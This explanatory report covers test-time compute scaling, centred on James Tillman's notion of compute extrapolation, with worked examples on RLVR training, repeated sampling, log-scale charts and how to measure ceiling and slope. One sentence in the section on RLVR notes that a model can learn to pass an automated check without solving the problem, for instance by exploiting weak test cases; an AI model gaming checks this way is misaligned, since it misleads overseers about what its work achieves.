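# AI models that keep improving with more test-time compute than they used in training

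## Test-time compute and the training that teaches models to use it

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. Giving the same model more of it can often improve the results, which researchers call test-time scaling. On 9 November 2026 the research group Forethought published James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay about models that keep improving when they get far more compute per task than they used in training. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation. He thinks it probably speeds up the most impressive advances in AI, makes evaluations of dangerous capabilities much harder and changes the race between AI developers.

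### Tokens, FLOP and context windows

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and writes one token at a time. It computes each new token using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP per token for every parameter in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Chinese models, describes a large version with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are active for each token. The rule gives about 10¹¹ FLOP per token and about 10¹⁶ FLOP for 100,000 tokens of reasoning, excluding the extra computation needed to relate each new token to earlier ones in a long text.

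Training takes far more compute. The matching rule for training is six FLOP per active parameter per token, and the same DeepSeek model was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text before any fine-tuning. That comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP, a billion times the compute used for the 100,000-token answer. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes the American developer Anthropic as putting most of its frontier models at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can therefore multiply the compute on one important task by a thousand and still use very little compared with the training run.

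The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The question, the reasoning so far and anything the model has looked up must all fit inside it. DeepSeek-V4's window holds a million tokens.

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to have the model write a longer chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings: no chain of thought, "High" and "Max". On Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, the large model solved 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3% in these settings. On SWE-Verified, which asks for fixes to real software bugs, it solved 73.6%, 79.4% and 80.6%. Going from no chain of thought to High therefore added 27 percentage points on Apex but only 5.8 on SWE-Verified, and going from High to Max added less on both.

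An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command. For its coding tests, DeepSeek gave the model a command line and a file editor, and limited it to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. An agent can use far more compute than a model answering a question because it reads and responds to the results of its own actions.

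### How training rewards longer reasoning

Models learn to use a long chain of thought well mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks and scores each answer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train large reasoning models after their initial training on text.

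Most leading developers disclose little about this training. DeepSeek is the main exception, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. In its first experiment, R1-Zero, the model received 32 questions at each training step and wrote 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. Each attempt contained a chain of thought and a final answer in a fixed format. A program then checked the answers by comparing mathematical results with known solutions and running code against test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format, but the content of its reasoning was not scored.

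The step ends with an update that compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward counts only correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, within limits that keep each change small. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

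R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although training did not reward length. It increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternative approaches, and the update reinforced whatever led to right answers.

Each attempt has a maximum length. For R1-Zero, the limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. Developers need some such limit because generating attempts accounts for most of the cost, as *DUET* (2026), a study of how to ration tokens during RLVR, confirms. Even at R1-Zero's lower limit, a single step could take almost 17 million tokens. *DUET* also found that choosing which questions get attempts, and how long the attempts may run, beat the standard method with half the tokens. That result comes from a small model trained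 on mathematics problems, but it gives developers a reason not to make every attempt as long as their budget allows.

The token cap affects what the model learns. An attempt that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer cannot be marked correct, so training favours reasoning that finishes in time. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's cap, both its scores and the length of its responses jumped, which suggests that the old cap had been holding them down. It is unclear whether the model needed practice at the new length or could have used the extra room straight away. The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek-V4's settings, since each had its own context window and length penalty during training. "Max" scores higher than "High", but it was also trained for longer reasoning.

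RLVR needs tasks that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. Even on these tasks, a model can learn to pass the check without solving the problem, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, acknowledges that the method mostly doesn't cover open-ended helpfulness. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek-V4's developers had the model grade attempts against written criteria, and trained it to grade well.

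### One long attempt or many

Extra test-time compute can be serial or parallel. Serial compute makes a single attempt longer. Each token builds on the ones before it, so the model can find and fix mistakes, but the user has to wait longer. Parallel compute runs many attempts at once. With enough machines, this takes hardly longer than one attempt, but no attempt can use what the others found, and the system has to select one at the end.

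When a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer, repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as its baseline for groups of agents. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty.

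Without a checker, the gains are smaller. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that o1 averaged 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. Voting fails on every problem where the most common answer is wrong. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. Submitting at random from the model's attempts would have earned 156 points on average, and a selection strategy raised this to 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could therefore write programs good enough for a gold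 medal, but there was no reliable way to pick them out within the 50-submission limit.

Serial and parallel compute can also be combined. Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, compared independent answers with chains of revisions, in which the model sees its earlier attempts and tries again. For the same number of answers, revising did slightly better. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on hard ones. One plausible reason is that a first attempt at an easy question is usually close to right, while a hard question may need a different approach. By choosing the mixture according to difficulty, Snell beat independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

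Tillman's essay relies on a different distinction, between methods a model learns and methods people apply from outside. Voting is external because the model writes each attempt independently and a few lines of code count the answers. Models learn to write long chains of thought through RLVR. Tillman's other examples of learned methods are looped transformers and groups of agents. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes data through a stack of layers. A looped transformer passes it through the same layers repeatedly, so extra loops add computation without adding parameters.

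Groups of agents can also be external, if a designer assigns the roles, but Jha and colleagues trained theirs instead. They ran four copies of a small model at once, each with its own copy of the task, its own token limit, and tools for sending and reading messages. If any copy succeeded, all four earned the reward, reduced by up to a quarter depending on how many tokens the team had used. In a branching maze search task, communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the groups beat equal numbers of independently trained agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

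The division matters because a learned method is trained only up to some maximum amount of compute, whether that is the longest chain, the most loops or, here, four agents. Voting has no such limit, because the model does the same thing for each vote whether there are 64 or 1,000. But a model trained in groups of four has to do something new in a group of sixteen, as another of the team's tasks shows. Each agent holds one number, and the group must put together the full list. If each number has a 0.9 probability of reaching a given agent and being recorded correctly, that agent gets the full list 73% of the time in a group of four but only 21% of the time in a group of sixteen. The larger group uses four times the compute and will do worse unless its communication becomes more reliable.

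### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

Results on test-time scaling usually come as a capability curve, a plot of a model's score against the compute it was allowed. OpenAI's o1 announcement made one version of it famous. It had two panels, both with AIME accuracy on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis was training compute in one panel and test-time compute in the other, and in both the dots climbed steadily. (Epoch AI reasons that the training axis counts only the reasoning stage, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with their initial training badly incomplete.)

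Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, such as ten. If a model gains ten points with each tenfold increase in compute and scores 40% for $1, it will score 50% for $10, 60% for $100 and 70% for $1,000. These scores form a straight line on the chart, but the first ten-point gain costs an extra $9 and the last costs an extra $900.

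Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many people misread the o1 results for this reason. A straight line on such a chart means that compute and cost must rise exponentially for steady gains, which Ord calls the "characteristic signature of brute force". Ord compared the chart with an experiment by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who ran models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best result. Their curves also looked straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord still guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but the chart gave little evidence either way.

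Comparisons between models are just as easy to get wrong. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than its predecessor, o1, on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but the expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times the compute of the cheapest o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Since OpenAI never showed the two models at the same budget, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the better model and how much from the extra compute.

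Ord considers only shifting the curve to the left a modest achievement, because it reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor, but that compute still grows exponentially as the score rises. Ord prefers a steeper curve, or one with a higher plateau, the level at which more compute stops raising the score. Ord's example of a steep curve is that of human experts on machine-learning research tasks, who gained more from extra time than language models did at the time.

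Exponential cost is a weaker objection than it may sound, though, because percentage points on a benchmark vary in value. Solving the hardest problems may be worth a thousand times as much as solving the easiest. The buyer needs to know how much compute can be added before the score stops improving.

We can't tell from the o1 chart, because OpenAI put no figures on the horizontal axis and did not mark the length of the longest training attempts. Tillman asks readers to imagine a model whose training attempts never exceeded 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Its curve might keep rising past that point, or it might go flat, so that a million tokens would bring no further improvement. There is at least a small precedent for continued improvement. Snell's revision model trained on chains of up to four revisions, and its answers kept improving after the fourth. But that was one older model with short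 answers, so it remains unclear what happens when a model that already reasons at length gets more compute than any of its training attempts had.

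## What counts as compute extrapolation and how it could be measured

Under Tillman's first definition, a model shows compute extrapolation if it keeps improving with more test-time compute than any training task used. For example, a model trained on at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task qualifies if it scores better with a million. If it does not, it shows only ordinary test-time scaling. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving at the maximum compute used in their training tasks.

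Tillman finds that people discussing test-time scaling seldom make this distinction, though some researchers had already made it under the name "extrapolation". In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the word for continued improvement when a model reasons past the largest token budget it had in training. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote it as an inequality. If H_train is the most tokens a model could write per attempt in training, and H_test is a larger budget at test time, the model extrapolates when its accuracy on the test problems is higher with H_test than with H_train.

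These definitions count tokens, whereas Tillman counts FLOP, which also covers loops and groups of agents. Ten times the tokens can take well over ten times the compute, because the total compute needed to relate tokens to earlier ones grows with the square of a chain's length, as Wu and colleagues calculate.

### From the maximum to the 99th percentile

One unusual task can distort a maximum. Tillman imagines a training run in which every task takes 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a trained model that keeps improving up to 10²¹ FLOP per task, so it extrapolates by a factor of 10,000. (At about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the figure for the large DeepSeek-V4 model, this is an increase from a million tokens to ten billion.) If the developer had also run a single training task at 10²¹ FLOP, the training maximum would rise to 10²¹. By the first definition the model would no longer extrapolate, even though one task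 would probably have hardly changed it. Tillman therefore replaces the maximum with a percentile.

The reference point is N, the 99th percentile of per-task training compute. At least 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N FLOP or less. The percentile weights tasks by their compute, so one task at 10²¹ FLOP counts as much as 10,000 tasks at 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the same method keeps improving results with 10N or 1,000N FLOP per task, it has some degree of compute extrapolation.

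Whether this solves the problem depends on the number of ordinary tasks, which the thought experiment leaves open. If there are a million, using 10²³ FLOP in total, one task at 10²¹ FLOP accounts for 0.99% of all compute, just under the 1% limit, and N stays at 10¹⁷. A second such task raises the share to 1.96%, and N jumps to 10²¹. It would take three large tasks to move N with a 98% cut-off, but only one with a 99.9% cut-off.

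| Cut-off | Large tasks that leave N at 10¹⁷, among a million ordinary ones | Ordinary tasks needed to outweigh one large task |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 | 490,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 990,000 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 9,990,000 |

Tillman writes that 98% or 99.9% would work about as well as 99%. That is wrong in this example, because at 99.9% a single outlier still determines the result, which the percentile was meant to prevent. The example is extreme, though, because it has no tasks between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, so N can only jump from one end of that gap to the other.

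Attempts in ordinary reinforcement learning vary in length much more smoothly. *RollPacker* (2025), a study of how to speed up this training, measured response lengths for a 14-billion-parameter model with a cap of 16,000 tokens. Three quarters of the responses were no longer than about 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the type of task, but the longest reached the cap. *APRIL* (2025), also about speeding up training, used a cap of 32,768 tokens and found that more than half the responses ended within a few thousand tokens, while a small share ran almost to the cap.

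Weighting by compute gives that tail a lot of influence. If 99 responses average 800 tokens and the hundredth runs to 16,000, the long one uses 17% of the tokens, and N equals the 16,000-token cap. If the total tokens are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of response length, from 1,000 to 16,000, the 98% cut-off falls at about 15,100 tokens, the 99% cut-off at 15,600 and the 99.9% cut-off at just under 16,000. Tillman is right that the choice of cut-off hardly matters for training of this sort. It could matter a great deal for a developer who trains mostly on short questions and adds a few agent tasks that run for days. That developer would do better to report N at several cut-offs.

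Tillman wants N to mark the level below which almost all the learning happens, but compute is only a rough guide to learning. Attempts that hit the cap raise N, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to reproduce that model, points out that they may get no reward even when their reasoning is sound. They therefore teach the model little about how to use a long chain well. A model could have an N of 16,000 tokens and almost no successful practice near that length.

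Applying the definition to a real run also requires deciding what counts as a "task". R1-Zero, the model from *DeepSeek-R1*, made about 5.3 million attempts in training, in 333,000 groups of 16 attempts at the same question. Changing N would take six outliers, each 10,000 times the usual size, if each attempt is a task, but only one if each group is. For chain-of-thought length, the single attempt seems the better unit, since the model has no access to its other attempts while it works.

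N also depends on which training counts. Tillman refers to the total training compute, but most of that usually goes into the initial training on text. R1-Zero's attempts would have totaled about 210 billion tokens even if every one had run to its cap, while DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens of text to train the later V4 model. If reasoning practice is less than 1% of the total and each training document counts as a task, N could shrink to the size of a document, and nearly every long chain of thought would count as extrapolation. The definition only makes sense if N covers the stage in which the model learned the method in question.

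The late steps of that stage tend to determine N, because developers often raise the token cap during training. According to the survey, DeepScaleR raised its cap from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and Skywork-OR1 went up to 32,000. R1-Zero's final cap was 65,536 tokens, so its N cannot exceed the compute for an attempt of that length.

### Ceiling and slope

One of Tillman's two proposed measures of how well a model extrapolates is its ceiling, the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves up to 20N and no further has a ceiling of 20. Tillman accepts that the exact value will be fuzzy, and believes that in many cases there will be no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million.

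The slope measures how fast the score rises beyond N compared with the trend below it. An evaluator fits a function f to the scores at compute levels up to N and extends it to a higher level C. The slope there is

p = (score at C − f(N)) / (f(C) − f(N))

The top of the fraction is the gain the model made beyond N, and the bottom is the gain it would have made if the earlier trend had continued. The slope is 1 if the trend didn't change at N and 0 if the curve went flat. In a diagram in Tillman's essay, a line that keeps rising at half the earlier rate has a slope of 0.5. The slope can also be negative, if the model does worse with more compute.

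Suppose the scores below N fit f(C) = 50 + 15·log₁₀(C/N), so that the model scores 50 at N and the trend adds 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At 100N the trend predicts 80, but the model scores 65, so the slope is (65 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.5. At 1,000N the trend predicts 95, but the model still scores 65, so the slope falls to 15/45, or about 0.33. Because the last tenfold increase didn't raise the score, the ceiling is at most 100N unless the score rises again with more compute.

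The ceiling could be much lower. A model that rose at half the old rate all the way to 100N would produce these two readings, with a ceiling of 100 and a slope of 0.5. So would a model that followed the old trend up to 10N, reached 65 there and stopped improving, which would have a ceiling of 10 and a slope of 1 up to that point. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need a reading at 10N, where the first model scores 57.5 and the second scores 65.

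The example also shows that the slope keeps falling after a model has reached its ceiling, because the predicted gain keeps growing. Tillman expects slopes to decline far past N in any case. A slope of 0.5, for example, therefore means little without the multiple of N at which it was measured.

### Fitting a trend to bounded, noisy scores

Most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%. The trend in the example reaches 100% at about 2,150N, and no model could keep a slope of 1 beyond that point. A strong model could therefore appear to have stopped extrapolating when it had only reached the maximum score.

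METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes a scale with no upper limit (METR, 2026). It replaces a success probability s with −log₁₀(1 − s), which counts the "nines" of reliability: 90% becomes 1, 99% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. The scale is suitable when even rare failures are serious, but using it changes f and therefore the slope.

Three curves that all pass through a score of 20 at N/100 and 50 at N show how much it changes them. The first is the trend from the example, the second is a straight line on the scale of nines, and the third is a power law. METR lists the first and third as common patterns in test-time scaling.

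| What each tenfold increase in compute does | Score at N/10 | Prediction for 100N | Slope if the model scores 65 at 100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 15 points | 35.0 | 80.0 | 0.5 |
| Multiplies the failure rate by 0.79 | 36.8 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
| Multiplies the score by 1.58 | 31.6 | 125.0 | 0.2 |

At N/10 the curves differ by about five points at most. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 35 has a standard error of nearly five points, so the data below N might not be enough to tell which curve is right. The power law can be ruled out because it predicts a score of 125, above the maximum of 100. The other two curves are both reasonable, but the model looks mediocre at extrapolation when compared with one and good when compared with the other.

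The ceiling depends less on f, since an evaluator can see directly whether the score is still rising, but the evaluator must decide how small a rise counts as none. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models from several generations at large token budgets for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They subtracted the score at half the token cap from the score at the full cap and converted the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They called growth weak if it was less than one point.

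One point per tenfold increase is 0.3 points per doubling, a very small gain to detect. Most of their benchmarks had 86 to 100 tasks, with five attempts at each under each set of conditions. With 500 attempts, one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points, and the curve still counts as a plateau. With two successes, it no longer does. They used only 12 tasks from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so one late success in 60 attempts adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase. The average gain on FrontierMath from one million to ten million tokens was 11.7 points, give or take 11.0.

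Their curves also cannot fall, because once an attempt has produced a correct answer, it counts as solved at every larger budget, even if the model later changes its answer. That is a fair way to measure what a model can reach, but when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions on which models often found a good answer and then moved away from it.

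METR raises a related problem with how scores are measured at different budgets. An evaluator can record the score at intervals during one long run or make a separate run for each budget. The two methods agree only if the model works the same way whatever its budget. A model that knows its budget may plan around it, as a person plans differently with a day to finish a job than with a week. The score at N in the middle of a 1,000N run could then be lower than the score of a run planned for N, which would make the gain beyond N look bigger than it is. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

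### What it means to use the same method

Tillman's definition requires the extra compute to go into "the same method" that the model used in training. A longer chain of thought seems to meet this requirement, but it is less clear whether a model is still using the same method once its record outgrows the context window and it has to work from summaries.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model to reason for up to 16,000 tokens, summarise the result, discard the reasoning and start again from the summary. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. That is 32 times the 16,000-token training budget they report, but eight times the longest chain of reasoning in this training set-up. The model went through three rounds of reasoning and summary on each problem, then practised reasoning from those summaries, so a chain could reach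 four rounds, or 64,000 tokens. In a later stage, the researchers stored summaries and continued from them on the next pass through the data, which made some chains longer and the true multiple smaller than eight.

N could reasonably be measured over a single round or over the whole chain. A single round is defensible because the model never wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning in one go, in training or afterwards, and never had to earn a reward for a whole chain at once. But N is supposed to measure how much compute went into a task, and a round that starts from a summary of earlier work depends on the compute used for that work. The chain therefore seems the better unit under Tillman's definition.

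Wu and colleagues also applied the procedure to the model before training it to use summaries. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points between 16,000 and 192,000 tokens, which they also call extrapolation. This fits Tillman's definition less well, because people added the summary loop from outside.

Evaluations of commercial models often run into this problem. McFadyen and colleagues replaced earlier parts of the record with a summary (context compaction) whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. They also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A model trained with compaction would be using a familiar method on a larger scale, while one trained without it would be doing something new. The score curve looks the same in either case, and outsiders generally don't know whether the model was trained with compaction.

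Adding agents can change the method as well as the amount of compute. Jha and colleagues trained groups of four, so a group of sixteen with the same limits per agent is the same method at four times the compute. But a group of sixteen is a new arrangement for a model that always trained alone, even though the total compute may be identical. An evaluator can avoid some of the confusion by changing one thing at a time, such as lengthening the chains while keeping the number of agents fixed.

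### When outsiders do not know N

Few developers publish the length of their training attempts, let alone how the compute was distributed. Tillman suspects this is one reason people have paid so little attention to compute extrapolation.

Outsiders can try to infer the figure from where a model normally stops, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model they started from. It has a context window of 262,144 tokens but finished 99% of its attempts at the HMMT problems within 16,000. They took this as a sign that its developer had trained it to write outputs of about that length.

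A model's typical output length is weak evidence of N. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* covers training runs in which one model settled at about 9,000 tokens under a cap of 24,000 and another at about 5,000 under a cap of 16,000. N could lie anywhere between the typical length and the cap. The method also fails for the models of most interest, those that have learned to keep working productively past their training length. They no longer stop at that length, so an estimate of N based on where they stop will be too high, and the extrapolation will go undetected.

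An error in N puts the ceiling off by the same factor. If the true N is ten times the estimate, a ceiling of 100 should be 10. The error also makes the slope less accurate, because the evaluator fits f to the wrong part of the curve.

A published cap on chain length in training gives a bound. For R1-Zero, any gain from chains longer than 65,536 tokens would be extrapolation, however the lengths below that were distributed. Without such a cap, outsiders can still plot scores against tokens or dollars and see where the curve flattens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) notes that if the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In that case, the highest multiple of N tested is also only a lower bound on the ceiling. AISI lists as an open question whether results at high budgets can be estimated from lower-budget runs, and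 a reliable slope would help with that.

Developers know N, so they could measure both quantities. They could publish a curve with its horizontal axis in multiples of N without revealing N, but nobody outside the company could check it.

### Where ceilings should be highest

Tillman expects the ceiling and slope to vary between domains. High ceilings should be easier to reach where a model can recognise small improvements, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. If so, compute extrapolation should spread to new domains as models get better at noticing slight differences in quality.

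Setlur and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a proposed equation is much easier than finding one, and the base model was better at checking. After training with budgets of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, the model solved still more problems when given 8 to 16 times its training budget. They also trained the same model to multiply long numbers without tools, a task on which it rarely checked its work. On this task, 16 times the compute improved accuracy by at most 2%.

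They then taught the model to check its multiplications, using worked examples from a larger model, and repeated the training, after which it extrapolated on multiplication too. This supports Tillman's reasoning more than a fixed ranking of domains, because the task was the same and only the model's ability to check itself had changed. However, the experiment covered only one small model and two toy tasks.

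Results from larger models are roughly consistent with this. AISI reports that gains seem strongest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. On HealthBench, where answers are graded against criteria written by physicians, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, fits the pattern less well. The models had no tools and no obvious way to confirm an answer, but they still gained 8.3 points on average between 64,000 and five million tokens without being told whether they were right. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which gave credit if any of the submitted answers was correct. Nobody outside the companies knows N for these models, so none of these plateaus can be used to set a limit on extrapolation.

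## Other reasons a score rises with compute

Longer tasks, repeated attempts, a more efficient model and the way evaluators record scores can each make a capability curve keep rising, even at budgets far above N, so a rising curve does not prove compute extrapolation.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

Suppose a model needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person, and always succeeds if it has enough tokens. A benchmark contains equal numbers of tasks lasting 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours. The model scores 25% with a cap of 250,000 tokens, 50% with a million, 75% with four million and 100% with 16 million. Plotted against the logarithm of the cap, these scores form a straight line. The score rises because a higher cap lets the model finish longer tasks, not because the model thinks harder about any of them. The example is plausible, since AISI found that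 the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to human working time.

A February 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, gives two reasons for the growth in compute per task. Models are taking on tasks that would take people longer, and they are using more compute relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. The essay uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second.

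Redwood's main chart plots cost against time horizon on logarithmic axes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The line for people is straight by definition, because a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much. Redwood expects a model's line to be similarly straight at first and then bend, after which each further gain takes more and more compute. The chart illustrates this with made-up data.

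The table below does the same with other invented figures. A person costs $100 an hour, and the model costs $5 for each hour the task would take a person, up to eight hours. Beyond that, doubling the task length takes eight times the compute, which is Redwood's example of what might happen where answers are easy to check.

| Task length | Cost of a person | Cost of the model | Model's cost as a share of the person's |
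|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $320 | 20% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $2,560 | 80% |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $20,480 | 320% |

Between one-hour and eight-hour tasks, the AI's cost grows eightfold but stays at 5% of the human cost, so Redwood would not call this inference scaling. After the bend, that percentage rises quickly, and gains from raising it must stop once a person is cheaper. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 came from better models whose cost stayed proportional to human cost over a longer range of tasks. One likely exception was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably involved spending much more on compute relative to human cost.

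Redwood compares compute with human cost, while Tillman compares it with N, so the two can classify the same result differently. Suppose the model that needs a million tokens per human hour also has an N of a million tokens. If it completes a ten-hour task with ten million tokens, it has worked productively at 10N, which is compute extrapolation. It is not inference scaling in Redwood's sense, because the model's cost relative to a person has not changed. Now suppose N is 20 million, and the model does better on a one-hour task with ten million tokens than with one million. This is inference scaling but not compute extrapolation, because the model is still working below N.

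Longer tasks are another possible explanation for a score rising with compute, mainly when the training tasks have become longer too. For example, a new model may use ten times as many tokens as its predecessor and score higher because its developer trained it on tasks ten times as long.

### Many attempts, and knowing which one is right

Repeated sampling can raise total compute to thousands of times N even though no single attempt exceeds N. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that Ord compared with the o1 chart. They gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. They measured coverage, which is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and selection (which they call precision), which is how often a correct attempt can be picked out from the rest.

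Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. On competitive programming problems, a model with two billion parameters went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, where unit tests can check each fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

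Selection was much harder on mathematics word problems, which had no automatic checker. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, coverage on the MATH dataset rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried to choose one answer by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Their accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 to several hundred attempts.

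For example, suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones. About 1% of attempts are then right and accepted, and about 2% are wrong and accepted. If the system submits an accepted answer at random, that answer is right only about a third of the time.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance of submitting a right answer |
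|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% |

More attempts cannot raise the last column much further, because they add accepted wrong answers as fast as right ones. Voting does even worse here because it picks the most common answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts will contain about 300 copies of it and ten right answers.

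Lucky guesses can also raise coverage. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by 2024 standards, went from 0.27% on MATH to 57% with 10,000 attempts. Only the final answer counted, so some of that gain presumably came from guessing. But when Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama 3's chains of thought that had led to correct answers on easier problems, they found the reasoning valid in more than 90%.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls testing models such as o1-preview on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The team expected the scores to level off soon, but they kept rising as it collected more samples.

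An evaluator can separate the effect of repeated sampling from that of longer reasoning by comparing one long run with several short ones at the same total compute. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% with one run to 60.6% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did better with one run of ten million tokens than with ten runs of a million. For those three models, longer runs gave a benefit that repeated sampling did not match, although the result rests on 12 problems and N could well have been above a million tokens.

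A single long run can also include repeated sampling. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' scores kept rising for 12 or 13 submissions within a run, and much of that work consisted of short, separate attempts. Resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when the models were told after each submission whether it was correct, and 9.3 when they were not. Retries can count as compute extrapolation if the model has learned to retry and to choose its own final answer. That is harder to argue when outside software prompts the retries and the evaluator credits any correct answer among them.

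### A newer model that needs fewer tokens

Greater efficiency shifts a capability curve to the left, which Ord considers a modest achievement. Brown and colleagues saw something close to this with repeated sampling. Within a family of models, the coverage curves had similar slopes and differed mainly in their horizontal position.

In a more recent example, the technology news site The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5 model reaches similar performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average. If that meant 26% fewer tokens at every score, a curve that gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute would rise by about two points at any given budget, but its plateau would stay at the same score.

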